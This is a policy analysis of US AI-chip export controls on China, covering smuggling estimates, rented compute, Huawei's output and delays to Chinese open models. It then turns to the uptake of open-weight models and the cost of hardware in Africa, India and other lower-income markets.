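DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai build their open-weight models while the United States restricts sales of AI chips to China. Those restrictions are therefore the best available test of whether control over hardware still affects what developers can build and release. The results are hard to interpret because the rules changed nearly every year, many chips reached China despite them, and Chinese companies could rent restricted chips abroad.

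### The rules up to January 2026

The first broad rules, in October 2022, restricted chips that combined high arithmetic speed with fast connections to other chips. They covered Nvidia's A100, which Chinese companies had been buying freely. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which computed about as fast as the A100 and H100 but had slower connections. It sold them legally in China for a year. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from the Chinese technology newsletter ChinaTalk, estimates that Chinese customers bought about 121,000 A800s and 116,000 H800s in that time.

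In October 2023 the Commerce Department restricted those two chips as well and set much stricter limits on arithmetic speed. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had about 15% of the arithmetic speed of the H200 but unusually fast memory. Training depends mostly on arithmetic speed, while generating text depends heavily on how fast a chip can read the model's weights from memory. The H20 was therefore poor for training but arguably better than an H100 for generating text. Chinese buyers bought almost 1.5 million of them.

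In December 2024, the United States extended its controls up the supply chain by restricting sales to China of high-bandwidth memory and more kinds of chipmaking machines. It also added 140 companies to the list of firms that need a licence to buy American technology.

The Trump administration halted H20 sales in April 2025 and let them resume three months later (Becher, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*), but China then restricted H20 imports. On 8 December 2025 the administration announced that it would also approve sales of the H200, which can do more than six times as much arithmetic per second as the H20.

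The implementing rule, published in the Federal Register (2026) on 15 January, replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips up to about the H200's level. A seller may ship to China and Macau no more than half as much of a product as it has shipped for use in the United States. Exporters must certify that the sales will not delay American orders, and an independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment. The presumption of denial still applies to Chinese companies' sites outside China, so a Chinese firm has a better chance of getting a licence for a data centre in Shanghai than for one in Malaysia.

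The department expected only about 100 extra licence applications a year. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026* reports that H200 shipments stalled amid regulatory uncertainty while Beijing pushed companies towards Chinese chips.

### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents entered China illegally through the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. The median is about 3% of the world's AI computing power and similar to the amount that xAI, a leading American developer, had at the time. Every smuggled chip has to leave the legitimate supply chain (diversion) and then reach a user in China (resale), so Epoch AI based its estimate on both stages.

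Epoch AI listed the cases of chip diversion alleged in indictments and press investigations in 2024 and 2025. They add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents, and two cases account for almost nine tenths of the total. US prosecutors have charged employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, with diverting \$2.5 billion worth of Nvidia servers. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had about 50,000 fewer chips in its data centres than it had imported. Neither case is proven. In the Supermicro indictment, prosecutors state outright only that \$510 million worth of servers reached China, though they allege that most of the rest did too. Malaysia's trade ministry said in November 2026 that it had not cleared Megaspeed or its local subsidiary of wrongdoing and was checking whether chips had left the country (Teoh, 2026, *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US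 to curb chip smuggling*). The one case in the list that Epoch AI ties to a plea deal involved 1,776 H100s.

Epoch AI then discounted cases that might be false or overstated, counting between half and all of the Supermicro servers, for example. It also scaled the total up to account for undetected smuggling, assuming that known cases make up between 10% and 80% of the whole, with a median of 25%. A simulation that sampled repeatedly from these ranges gave a median of 530,000. (Dividing 282,000 by 25% would give 1.1 million, and the discounts account for the difference.) Nobody knows the true detection rate, which affects the result more than any other input.

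The resale estimate multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one sells. Reporters found 70 to 100 sellers in 2024, and Epoch AI assumed that each seller sold between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. Because both numbers are uncertain, the estimate ranges widely, from 230,000 to 2.3 million chips, with a median of 700,000.

Epoch AI averaged the two sets of results, giving more weight to diversion. The combined range is narrower than either original range, which is justified only if the errors in the two estimates are independent. They are not entirely independent, because several cases appear in both lists and both draw on the same newspaper investigations, so the real uncertainty is probably somewhat larger than the published range. ChinaTalk's estimate of 452,000 is well inside that range, but it is weak confirmation because ChinaTalk started from a 2024 figure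 by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, and Epoch AI took its resale method from the same work. News of the Supermicro case alone also raised ChinaTalk's median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000.

Trade statistics offer a more independent check. *Trade data consistent with \$3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz, Epoch AI, September 2026) compares Chinese and Malaysian records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded \$3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only \$0.6 billion of exports to China. If the \$3.2 billion difference bought as much computing power per dollar as the servers in the Supermicro case, it would equal about 180,000 H100-equivalents, over a quarter of the median smuggling estimate. However, trade partners' records often disagree for innocent reasons. For example, an importer may record where goods originated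 while the exporter records only their next stop. Some of the servers may also not have contained controlled chips.

Customs officers have caught very little by comparison. Malaysia seized 72 servers worth S\$16.7 million in June 2026 (The Straits Times, *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth \$16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport*, 2026). Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted \$12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) reported another seizure, worth \$12.2 million, that October. C4ADS (2026), a research group that traces illicit networks, found 50 diverted shipments worth a total of \$13.4 million in trade records from 2023 to 2025. Each of these sums is less than 1% of the Malaysian gap. C4ADS says its count is almost certainly too low because it includes only chips named in the documents.

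### Rented and legally bought chips

Smuggled chips would make up about a third of China's computing power at Epoch AI's median estimate, but that share leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Those rented chips are the largest category in ChinaTalk's count.

| Source of computing power | Central estimate (H100-equivalents) | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million |
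| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Bought legally from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 190,000–1.35 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

When rented chips are included, smuggled chips make up less than a quarter of the total, even by Epoch AI's higher estimate. H100-equivalents measure only arithmetic performance, so the 1.5 million H20s count as 224,000, which greatly understates their usefulness for running trained models.

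The rented figure is the least certain of the four. ChinaTalk added up known projects, the largest of which is a ByteDance and Oracle cluster in Johor, Malaysia, then scaled up the total to account for undiscovered ones. Industry figures from Malaysia make the result plausible. Teoh reports that about half of the country's 1.4 gigawatts of data centre capacity is thought to serve the Chinese market. If that half held only H100 servers drawing 10.2 kilowatts each, it could power about 550,000 H100s, ignoring cooling. Some of the capacity surely goes to ordinary servers, but newer chips would provide more computing for the same power.

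ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can use chips rented abroad for large training runs, because of the delay in sending data over long distances. This seems wrong for a run inside one data centre, where the chips exchange data locally and the developer in China only sends instructions and collects the result. The delay would be a serious obstacle to pooling chips across several countries. KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026), a German news summary, cites a report in The Information that Nvidia chips abroad were decisive in developing Kimi K3. If so, the most capable Chinese open model of mid-2026 depended on chips that its developer could not have bought for use in China. The rules largely permitted such rentals until November 2026, when the Commerce Department acted to limit them (CBS News, *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access*).

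A companion to ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* also arrived at 2.8 million H100-equivalents, by estimating how much computing China's AI services and training runs need. The match is weaker evidence than it looks because it depends on the assumption that only 20% of China's chips are working at any moment. The method finds a minimum need of 558,000 H100-equivalents, which implies a total of 2.8 million if 20% are working, 5.6 million if 10% are, and 1.9 million if 30% are. The 20% assumption is also hard to reconcile with a severe shortage, since companies desperate for chips would try not to leave four fifths of them idle. Either many of the chips are in transit or hard to use, or the method misses a good deal of demand.

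### Huawei's output

Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will probably make about 1.5 million of them in 2026, nearly twice as many as in 2025. Nvidia will probably make 5.9 million, and its average chip does between six and seven times as much computation as Huawei's. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's output will match the computing power of 880,000 Nvidia H100 chips and Nvidia's that of 23 million, which puts Huawei's total at less than 4% of Nvidia's. The highest share within Epoch AI's range is 6%.

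Memory is the tightest limit on Huawei's chip output. Half of its chips for 2026 use slower, more ordinary memory. Of the rest, about 510,000 depend on foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that Huawei stockpiled or smugglers supplied, and only about 240,000 use HBM made in China. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. If Huawei then had to rely on Chinese HBM alone, its output could stay near 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. ChinaTalk's figure for Chinese-made chips therefore overstates China's independence. A teardown of Huawei's leading 2025 chip also found processor dies from TSMC and memory from South Korea.

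Huawei's chips compare better when price is taken into account. Epoch AI assumes that the newest Ascend model will cost \$20,000, half the price of Nvidia's B300. At those prices, the B300 does about 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar, but the two chips offer the same memory speed per dollar. Huawei's chips may therefore be quite competitive for running an existing model, including an open one, but a costly way to train a new one. Poor software puts Chinese chips at a further disadvantage. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes their programming tools as unstable and badly documented, and predicts that Chinese developers will keep preferring Western chips for training.

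Huawei's large AI data centres are also much smaller than American ones. The one at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

### Whether China is short of chips because of the controls

Supporters of the controls argue that they leak badly but still leave China far behind. McGuire made this case against the H200 decision in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a report for the Council on Foreign Relations, arguing that Huawei cannot catch up with Nvidia. The figures confirm that China is short of chips. ChinaTalk's figure of 2.8 million H100-equivalents for China, which includes all smuggled and rented chips, is about a seventh of the world's total. Nvidia will produce that much in roughly six weeks of 2026, so leaks that are large for China are still small compared with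 the American supply.

It is harder to show that the controls caused the shortage. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. They would therefore probably have bought far fewer chips than their American rivals even without restrictions. China's restrictions on the H20 also kept out chips that the United States had approved for export.

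Grey-market prices are the best direct evidence that the controls restrict China's supply of AI chips. Epoch AI found that smuggled chips can sell in China for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price. In one case, chips that cost \$50 million from the manufacturer sold for \$103 million. Buyers would not pay that much if they could easily get the chips elsewhere. When the United States allowed H20 sales again in July 2025, demand for smuggled chips seemed to fall, at least at first, which also suggests that the controls had caused a shortage.

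Tom's Hardware's *Huawei still can't match Nvidia on AI chips*, reporting on the Council's study, concluded instead that Huawei's weakness weakens the rationale for export controls. That would follow if the controls were meant to stop Huawei from overtaking Nvidia. If they are meant to keep Chinese AI developers behind, McGuire has the better argument, because withholding chips works only when the developers can't get a good substitute.

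### Whether the controls have failed anyway

Critics of the controls point out that DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai came within months of the frontier while the controls were in force. After K3's launch, Zhang (2026), in *Reported US push to ban Chinese AI models reflects anxiety*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quoted Chinese experts who said that American restrictions would not stop China's progress. Even allowing for benchmarks that overstated K3's abilities, an American lead of a few months may seem a poor result for four years of controls.

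The models' implications for export controls depend on which chips the developers used. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* reports that DeepSeek's parent, the trading firm High-Flyer, had more than 10,000 A100s by mid-2022, before the first controls. DeepSeek trained V3, the base for R1, on H800s, which were legal to buy until October 2023. Its success is therefore weak evidence about the tighter rules that followed, but it does count against the 2022 rules, which limited the connections between chips and barely limited their computing speed. K3 apparently relied on rented chips. Both developers used a supply that the rules had left open, which is evidence of gaps in the rules and does not show that chips have stopped mattering.

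Controls on a country's total supply can make chips scarce and expensive, but however well drafted, they cannot keep a well-funded developer from getting the small share that one efficient training run needs. DeepSeek reported that V3's final training run took 2.788 million H800-hours, which is about 1,900 chips working for two months. That is less than 2% of the H800s China bought legally, and still less than 3% if DeepSeek understated the figure by a third. The shortage has a larger effect on other activities, such as running experiments and serving customers.

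Critics also argue that the controls gave China's chip industry a captive market. Huawei's sales have certainly grown fast, although the figures from two sources are hard to reconcile. The company expected \$12 billion of AI chip revenue in 2026, up from \$7.5 billion in 2025, according to a Financial Times report that Tom's Hardware summarised. *Escape Velocity*, a study by the consultancy Futurum, has quarterly revenue rising from \$340 million in the third quarter of 2023 to \$4.73 billion in the last quarter of 2025. That one quarter would be 63% of the Financial Times' total for the year.

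It is much less clear how much of this growth the controls caused, because demand for AI chips rose everywhere and China was subsidising its chip industry long before 2022. Losing access to Nvidia's best products probably sent customers to Huawei, but the same policy also restricts the machines and memory Huawei needs to supply them. The net effect on Huawei depends on how well the controls on finished chips and the controls on these inputs each work. For now the input controls seem to matter more, because Huawei has plenty of orders and too little good memory. A breakthrough in Chinese memory production would change that.

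SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* supports parts of both arguments. It reports that using Huawei chips delayed DeepSeek's next model, and that DeepSeek still ran most of its inference on Western hardware. It also reports that scarcity pushed Chinese engineers to use chips more efficiently, such as by processing many users' requests together and using separate machines to read prompts and write answers. These savings are permanent, and American companies can use the methods too once DeepSeek or others publish them.

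Nobody can observe how Chinese AI would have developed without the controls. One would expect a steady lag of a few months if compute hardly mattered, but also if a serious shortage of compute held Chinese developers back while distillation and borrowed ideas pulled them forward by about the same amount. Separating these explanations would require data that neither side has, especially how many chips Chinese companies would have bought without the controls and how much of their models' ability comes from American models' outputs. A sudden change in one of the things helping Chinese developers keep up would make it easier to separate the explanations, and two changed in late 2026.

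### The delays of November 2026

Insiders cited by Reuters and The Information, whose reporting KIberblick relays, say Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November 2026 but now aims for the end of the year. They say the new limits on renting could push the launch into the first quarter of 2027 or later. They also say Moonshot's interval between flagship models could grow from six months to twelve or more if it loses all access to computing abroad, which would put Kimi K4 in mid-2027.

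For DeepSeek, no report names a delayed model. *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (The News International, 2026) says that DeepSeek's researchers estimated they were three to six months behind American models and thought the gap could reach nine months if they could no longer distil those models at all. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) gives the same upper figure and mentions both export controls and a crackdown on distillation.

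These reports do not prove that chip controls work. So far, the reported delay to GLM-5.5 is mostly evidence about access to American models. The model was due in November, and the rule on rented chips took effect on 19 November, too late to explain much of the delay. The News International says that American companies' measures against distillation had already held the model up. In September, Anthropic had disclosed that it had intercepted nearly 200 million exchanges with Claude that it linked to suspected distillation by Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. DeepSeek's nine-month estimate is also about distillation. The effect of losing rented chips is still a forecast. The clearest sign of it is that Moonshot cancelled a \$150 million deal for Nvidia chips in an Indonesian data centre.

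The insiders may also have reasons to exaggerate. A company that is behind schedule would rather blame US controls than its own engineers, and Chinese companies may hope that reports of damage will win them support from the Chinese government. But a company that sells access to its models has little to gain from telling customers that the next one will be late. If chips matter as much as the supporters say, the lag should grow in 2027 as developers use up the computing time they have already secured.

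### What this means for open models

Chip controls can affect an open model only before its release. Many of the leading open models come from a few Chinese companies, so restricting those companies' chips could still slow the spread of new capabilities. This delay would be a side effect of rules aimed at a rival, but it would help a government worried about misuse.

The effect of slower releases on the lag between open and closed models can be estimated roughly. Suppose a developer's new model is *L* months behind the closed frontier on release, and its next one follows *T* months later. The lag grows by a month every month between releases, so it averages *L* + *T*/2. If Moonshot were the only source of strong open models, doubling its release interval from six months to twelve would add three months to the average lag, which Epoch AI put at four months in early 2026. If three equally good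 developers took turns releasing models, each at six-month intervals, a new model would arrive every two months. Doubling all three intervals would extend that to four months and add only one month to the average lag. The increase would be even smaller if only Moonshot slowed down. It would be larger if scarce chips also made each new model weaker, which would increase *L*.

The evidence that any of this has happened is weak. The reports that rented chips were decisive for K3, and that Huawei's chips delayed a DeepSeek model, suggest that hardware limits these companies. But the measured lag gives no clear sign of a slowdown. It grew by only about a month on Epoch AI's index, which is small given the measure's uncertainty, and it shrank in cyber skills.

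If Chinese companies released fewer open models, other developers could also fill the gap. OpenAI and LG have published open-weight models, and American companies can buy all the chips they can afford. A chip shortage might also encourage Chinese companies to release their weights, since a developer with too few chips to serve its customers can let them run the model on other hardware. This is conjecture, but if it is right, tighter controls would lead to fewer Chinese models and give their developers more reason to release the weights.

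## Open models and cheap hardware in Africa and other lower-income markets

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, even people in countries that own hardly any AI chips can use it. Accounts of AI's spread in lower-income markets often don't distinguish between using free chatbots, paying to use models that a company hosts, downloading and adapting open weights, and owning hardware. Compute-based governance affects each of these differently. A company can block someone from using its chatbot, but it can't take back weights they have already downloaded. Chatbot use in these markets is growing quickly. A much smaller group of developers adapts open models, and most of these countries own very few AI chips.

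### Chatbot users

Microsoft publishes the broadest comparison between countries, which estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product in a given period. In the second quarter of 2026, the share was 16.2% in the Global South and 28.8% in the Global North, according to 凤凰网's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), a Chinese news report on the latest figures. The country figures below come from the previous quarter's report, Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026).

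| Country | First half of 2025 | First quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 26.3% | 31.3% |
| South Africa | 19.3% | 23.1% |
| Brazil | 15.6% | 19.1% |
| India | 14.2% | 17.6% |
| Indonesia | 11.7% | 14.1% |
| Nigeria | 8.7% | 10.1% |
| Kenya | 7.8% | 8.7% |
| Bangladesh | 6.5% | 7.8% |
| Uganda | 6.4% | 7.6% |

AI use grew at nearly the same rate in the Global North (26%) and the Global South (24%) between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. Because the South started from a lower base, the gap still grew from 9.8 to 12.6 percentage points, which Microsoft describes as a widening divide.

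Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) explains that Microsoft gives a country its region's average when it has too little data. Nigeria has exactly the same figures as eleven other West African countries in every period, and Uganda has the same as seven of its neighbours. The best available number for Nigeria, the most populous country in Africa, therefore seems to be an average for West Africa.

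*Measuring AI Diffusion* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025) estimates AI use from anonymised records of activity on Microsoft's own products, adjusted for how many people have devices and how many go online by phone. The method is less suited to countries where few people own a Windows computer, because the results there depend heavily on those adjustments. It also counts someone who asked one question the same as someone who works with a chatbot all day.

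Estimates of AI use can vary widely depending on the method. Whitehead (2026), in *Kenya Records World's Highest AI Usage at 97.5%*, contrasted Microsoft's 8.7% for Kenya with a survey's 97.5%. ITWeb Africa's *Kenya tops global AI usage rankings* reported that the survey figure was the share of Kenyan internet users who had used an AI tool in the past month, the highest of 54 countries. The survey asked only people who were already online and defined AI very broadly. Reframed's *South Africa’s AI adoption is outpacing the continent* says the definition included the summaries above Google search results and automatic features inside Microsoft Office.

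Excluding people who are offline explains only part of the difference. A senior Kenyan official told Talk Africa that 60% of people within range of a mobile network stay offline. If 40% of adults are online and 97.5% of them use AI, then 39% of all adults use it, which is still over four times Microsoft's figure. The broad definition of AI use probably accounts for much of the rest. Microsoft's narrower measure is more useful for questions about control, because seeing a search summary is weak evidence that someone has access to a capable model.

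Lack of internet access limits AI use more than lack of access to models does. Microsoft reports that 66% of people in the Global South use the internet, compared with 90% in the North. Dividing AI use by internet use suggests that roughly 23% of internet users in the South use AI, compared with 31% in the North. If the South had the North's level of internet access and new users behaved like existing ones, about 21% of its people would have used AI in early 2026, closing nearly half of the gap with the North. This estimate is probably too high, since people who are still offline tend to have less money and fewer digital skills.

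Microsoft's *Global AI adoption in 2025* estimates that usage of the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek is two to four times as high in Africa as in other regions, and attributes this to its free chatbot, open licence and partners such as Huawei. Microsoft competes with DeepSeek, but it has no obvious reason to exaggerate a competitor's success. Most people who use the chatbot have not downloaded the model. DeepSeek runs it on its own servers and can refuse them service, so a provider can still control their use, although American companies cannot.

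### Paying customers and firms

Microsoft's measure does not separate paying users from non-paying ones, and what users have to pay for keeps changing. OpenAI introduced a cheaper ChatGPT subscription in India in August 2025 at ₹399 a month, then offered it free for a year from that November. The number of Indian subscribers would therefore be a poor measure of how many people are willing to pay.

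The evidence on firms is somewhat better. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) finds that AI adoption among firms in developing countries has risen rapidly to match the rate in the United States, but that developing countries still lag, especially in more complex uses and among smaller firms. Both can be true if many firms have tried a chatbot but few have built AI into their operations. Firms named lack of knowledge and high costs as their main reasons for not adopting AI. Government agencies in lower-income countries mostly use predictive AI, such as early-warning systems, which often needs far less computing power than a large language model.

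### Downloaded and adapted models

Hugging Face offers the best measure of how many people adapt open weights. By late 2026, developers had published more than 150,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models there and 83,000 of Google's, according to *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa* (Munga, 2026). Qwen had a little over 100,000 derivatives in October 2025, when Hugging Face published *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025).

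These are worldwide totals, so they cannot show how much of the work happens in Africa or India. They also count versions of a model rather than projects or users, so a developer who compresses one model to seven different sizes may add seven derivatives. Models that companies adapt privately are not counted.

Sunbird AI, a Ugandan organisation, took two of Alibaba's Qwen 3 models, with 14 billion and 32 billion parameters, and trained them further for Ugandan languages to make Sunflower. Africa has more than 2,000 living languages, and the companies that build large models concentrate on those with the most speakers, such as Swahili and Yoruba. *Sunflower* (2026), a paper on the project, argues that it is more efficient to build for one region at a time. Uganda's government helped launch Sunflower on 11 October 2025. According to the Ministry of ICT's *Uganda launches an Artificial Intelligence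 (AI) language model*, people often call it "the ChatGPT for Uganda". A sample question in an earlier version of the paper, *Sunflower* (2025), asks in a Ugandan language how to apply for a passport.

Sunbird AI's larger model, Sunflower-32B, covers 31 Ugandan languages and English. Sunbird reports that it translates more accurately than Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-4o. Sunbird ran that comparison on its own internal benchmark, and both rivals are now old, so it is weak evidence about today's best models. Still, a small team could plausibly beat a much larger company on languages that the company had mostly ignored.

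For a later model, Sunbird first trained Qwen on ordinary text in the new languages and then on examples of instructions and good responses. This kind of work needs little computing. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter per token, so training a 14-billion-parameter model on a billion further tokens (an illustrative amount, not Sunbird's figure) takes about 8.4 × 10¹⁹ operations. One H100 running at 30% of its top speed could do that in a little over three days. At the \$5.60 per chip-hour that Sastry and colleagues used, it would cost about \$440. The European Union's lower threshold, 10²³ operations, is about 1,200 times higher. Alibaba had already done the expensive training, so a control on large quantities of chips would not have blocked Sunbird's work.

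The model can also be cheap to run. Sunbird AI published compressed versions of the 14-billion-parameter model that work without a dedicated graphics card, though they lose some precision (*Sunflower-14B-GGUF*).

Sunbird chose Gemma, Google's family of open-weight models, for some of its newer work. Munga reports that the smaller Gemma models cost about the same to train as Qwen 3 but need less computing power to run, fit on phones and can handle speech, which matters where many people cannot read well. Sunbird AI's *Sunflower-Gemma4-E2B* describes a preview version that processes text and speech in 69 African languages and accepts recordings of up to 30 seconds. Its 5 billion parameters would take up about 2.5 gigabytes at 4 bits each.

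Munga calls this a switch, but Sunbird kept using Alibaba's models too. Its *Sunflower-Qwen3.5-9B* covers 67 African languages and uses a newer Qwen model than the original Sunflower. This supports Munga's larger argument that African developers choose whatever suits the job and have no loyalty to China. It also means no single supplier can cut them off. If Alibaba stopped publishing weights, Sunbird could continue with Google's models or the Qwen weights it already has.

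So far, few people seem to download these models. In August 2026, Sunbird AI's Hugging Face page showed 869 downloads for the 14-billion-parameter Sunflower, 783 for the Qwen3.5 version, 563 for the Gemma version and 36 for the 32-billion-parameter model. The counts vary a lot, as the 14-billion-parameter model had shown 3,680 downloads in June. They are also a poor guide to the number of users, because one download can supply an app with thousands of users, while a developer testing a server may download the same file many times.

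### National programmes and data centres

Ownership of AI chips is far more concentrated than use. Epoch AI estimates that less than a fifth of the world's AI computing power is outside the United States and China, and that share includes Europe, Japan and the Gulf states as well as lower-income countries. The estimate is based on customs records, which show where chips are but not always where their users are, so a cluster in Malaysia counts as Malaysian even if a company in Beijing rents all of it.

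India has one of the largest public programmes in a lower-income country. The IndiaAI Mission, which the government approved in March 2024 with a budget of about \$1.25 billion, subsidises the rental of chips from private cloud companies. By late 2025 it offered around 38,000 chips to start-ups, universities and public bodies at about ₹65 (75 US cents) an hour. This price is less than a seventh of the one Sastry and colleagues used, though market prices had fallen since then.

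The programme makes a real difference to Indian developers but adds very little to the world's total AI computing power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put that total at over 15 million H100-equivalents. Even if every chip in the Indian programme were as powerful as an H100, which many are not, the programme would account for about 0.25% of the total. At the rate Epoch AI estimates for 2026, Nvidia takes about 15 hours to produce as much computing power as the whole programme has.

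Africa's best-known project is smaller still. Cassava Technologies, a pan-African telecoms and data centre company, announced in March 2025 that it would install 3,000 Nvidia chips in South Africa and later expand to Egypt, Kenya, Morocco and Nigeria. If the chips were H100s working as a single machine, they would take just over four months to reach the European Union's systemic-risk threshold of 10²⁵ operations. Cassava planned to rent them to many customers, so a single run that long is unlikely.

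In 2025 the Indian government allotted 4,096 H100s for six months to Sarvam AI, a start-up in Bangalore, to build a model for Indian languages. Running at 30% of their top speed for the whole period, the chips could perform about 1.9 × 10²⁵ operations, nearly as many as it took to train GPT-4. A middle-income country can therefore pay for a model that would have been at the frontier in 2023.

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) puts the historical growth in training compute for leading models at 4.1 times a year. Three years of growth from GPT-4 at that pace gives about 1.4 × 10²⁷ operations for a leading model in 2026. If all 38,000 Indian chips were H100s in one building with no other users, they would need almost four years to perform that many.

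India would have to increase its chip purchases very quickly to keep its share. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. A country that doubled its purchases every year would fall further behind.

### Whether hardware is getting cheap

Data-centre computing is getting cheaper relative to the work it does. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while its raw computing power grew 2.6 times. Newer chips are better suited to running models, and people in poorer countries benefit from this when they use a hosted service.

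Machines that can run a good model at home remain expensive. Nvidia's RTX 5090, the top gaming card, had a list price of \$1,999 at its launch in January 2025. The card alone, without the rest of the computer, cost nearly two years of Uganda's economic output per person. Nvidia's DGX Spark, a small desktop AI computer with 128 gigabytes of memory, went on sale that October for \$3,999. It can hold far larger models than a gaming card, but it generates text more slowly because its memory is slower.

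However, a shortage of ordinary memory chips began to push up their prices steeply in late 2025. Manufacturers had moved production towards the high-bandwidth memory used in AI chips, and data centres were buying much of the rest. Makers of phones, graphics cards and small AI computers compete for the same supply. Cheap phones are especially vulnerable because memory makes up a larger share of their cost and their makers have little profit margin to absorb an increase. The growth of large data centres can therefore make hosted AI cheaper but raise the cost of owning a device that runs a model locally.

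Many people also lack a device that could run even a small model. According to the World Bank, far more people in developing countries own a mobile phone than a smartphone, and in low-income countries not everyone has even a basic phone. In Kenya, where 4G coverage is common, the official quoted by Talk Africa blamed limited digital skills and the price of devices for keeping people offline.

Electricity and data add running costs. A computer with a top graphics card might draw 700 watts under load. Running it at that load for eight hours a day would cost about \$34 a month at 20 US cents per kilowatt-hour, more than a third of Uganda's monthly output per person. Microsoft puts access to electricity at 89% in the Global South, but a household counts as having access even if its supply often fails.

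A model on the phone works without a connection once downloaded, which makes it much more useful where the signal is weak or absent. Crane AI Labs gave this reason for building a Swahili model on the 1-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3, according to Google DeepMind's *Swahili Gemma 1B from Crane AI Labs bridges the gap*. Saving money on data would rarely justify the download for text conversations, because a hosted chatbot uses so little. The compressed version of Sunbird's 9-billion-parameter model is about 7.9 gigabytes, which would cost around \$8 to download at a dollar per gigabyte.

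The premise that AI hardware is cheap is true for small models that run on phones people already own and for models that somebody else hosts, but it is mostly false for the leading open models, which need server hardware that few organisations in these countries can afford.

### Chinese chips abroad

If Huawei sold large numbers of AI chips in these markets, buyers there could expand their computing power without American permission. There is little sign of such sales so far. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced a plan to install 3,000 Huawei Ascend chips, but her ministry withdrew the statement almost immediately. Three thousand chips with the average performance of Huawei's 2026 output would equal fewer than 1,800 H100s. In July 2025 the press reported that Huawei was offering a few thousand older chips to buyers in the Gulf and Thailand but had not yet completed a sale.

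Hugging Face wrote in October 2025 that the global expansion of China's chip industry was "yet to be decided". IFP, a Washington think tank that supports strict export controls, argues that Huawei and other Chinese companies cannot make enough AI chips for their own market, let alone for export. Huawei's output, less than 4% of Nvidia's, supports this. Beijing could still export a few thousand chips for diplomatic reasons, which would matter a great deal to a small country but would barely change the balance of computing power.

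Chinese models could later help Chinese chips sell abroad. Huawei's chips could run DeepSeek's V3.2-Exp from the day of its release, and a country whose companies already depend on such models would find it easier to buy the hardware too. But Huawei would have to solve its memory problem first.

### The effect on the chokepoint

Most AI use in lower-income markets is still through chatbots, and the companies that run them could monitor it. Downloading a model's weights removes that control, and Sunflower shows that a small organisation can then adapt the model for a few hundred or a few thousand dollars. This makes misuse harder for governments to prevent, though how much harder depends on the model. A translation model with 5 billion parameters is very unlikely to help an attacker much, while a copy of GLM-5.3 might, although running it takes server hardware or a willing host.

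Uptake has much less effect on control over training. *Dror Poleg's Data Dashboard*, which charts Epoch AI's data, shows that the United States and China account for nearly all the compute used to train frontier models. Thousands of new Qwen derivatives in Africa would not change that, since each one reuses training that Alibaba has already paid for. The World Bank argues that developing countries do not need to build trillion-dollar, all-purpose models and should instead adapt existing ones to local languages and institutions.

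This strategy depends on a few foreign companies continuing to publish good models. The World Bank finds that the share of notable new models that are open has fallen steadily since 2020, and warns that today's favourable conditions may not last. If these companies stopped publishing, developers could keep using the models they had already downloaded, but those would fall further behind each year. Restricting chips may also increase demand for open models. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* argued that American limits on chip sales to middle-tier countries would give those countries a reason to rely on open-source AI, with China as its main supplier.

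The capacity to train large models is most likely to spread to countries that host data centres for foreigners. SemiAnalysis' *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls* counted about 3 gigawatts of data centre capacity under construction in Malaysia, and described similar growth in India and Brazil. If used entirely for H100 servers, Malaysia's 3 gigawatts could power about 2.4 million chips, which is enough for a frontier training run and more than 60 times as many as India's public programme offers. But foreign companies would own or rent most of this capacity, so Malaysia would gain legal authority over the buildings but not necessarily the skills or the right to use the chips. Control over training would depend on what Malaysia required of its tenants and what the United States required of Malaysia before allowing chip exports.

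## Mobile phones, solar panels and cheap laptops as earlier leapfrogs

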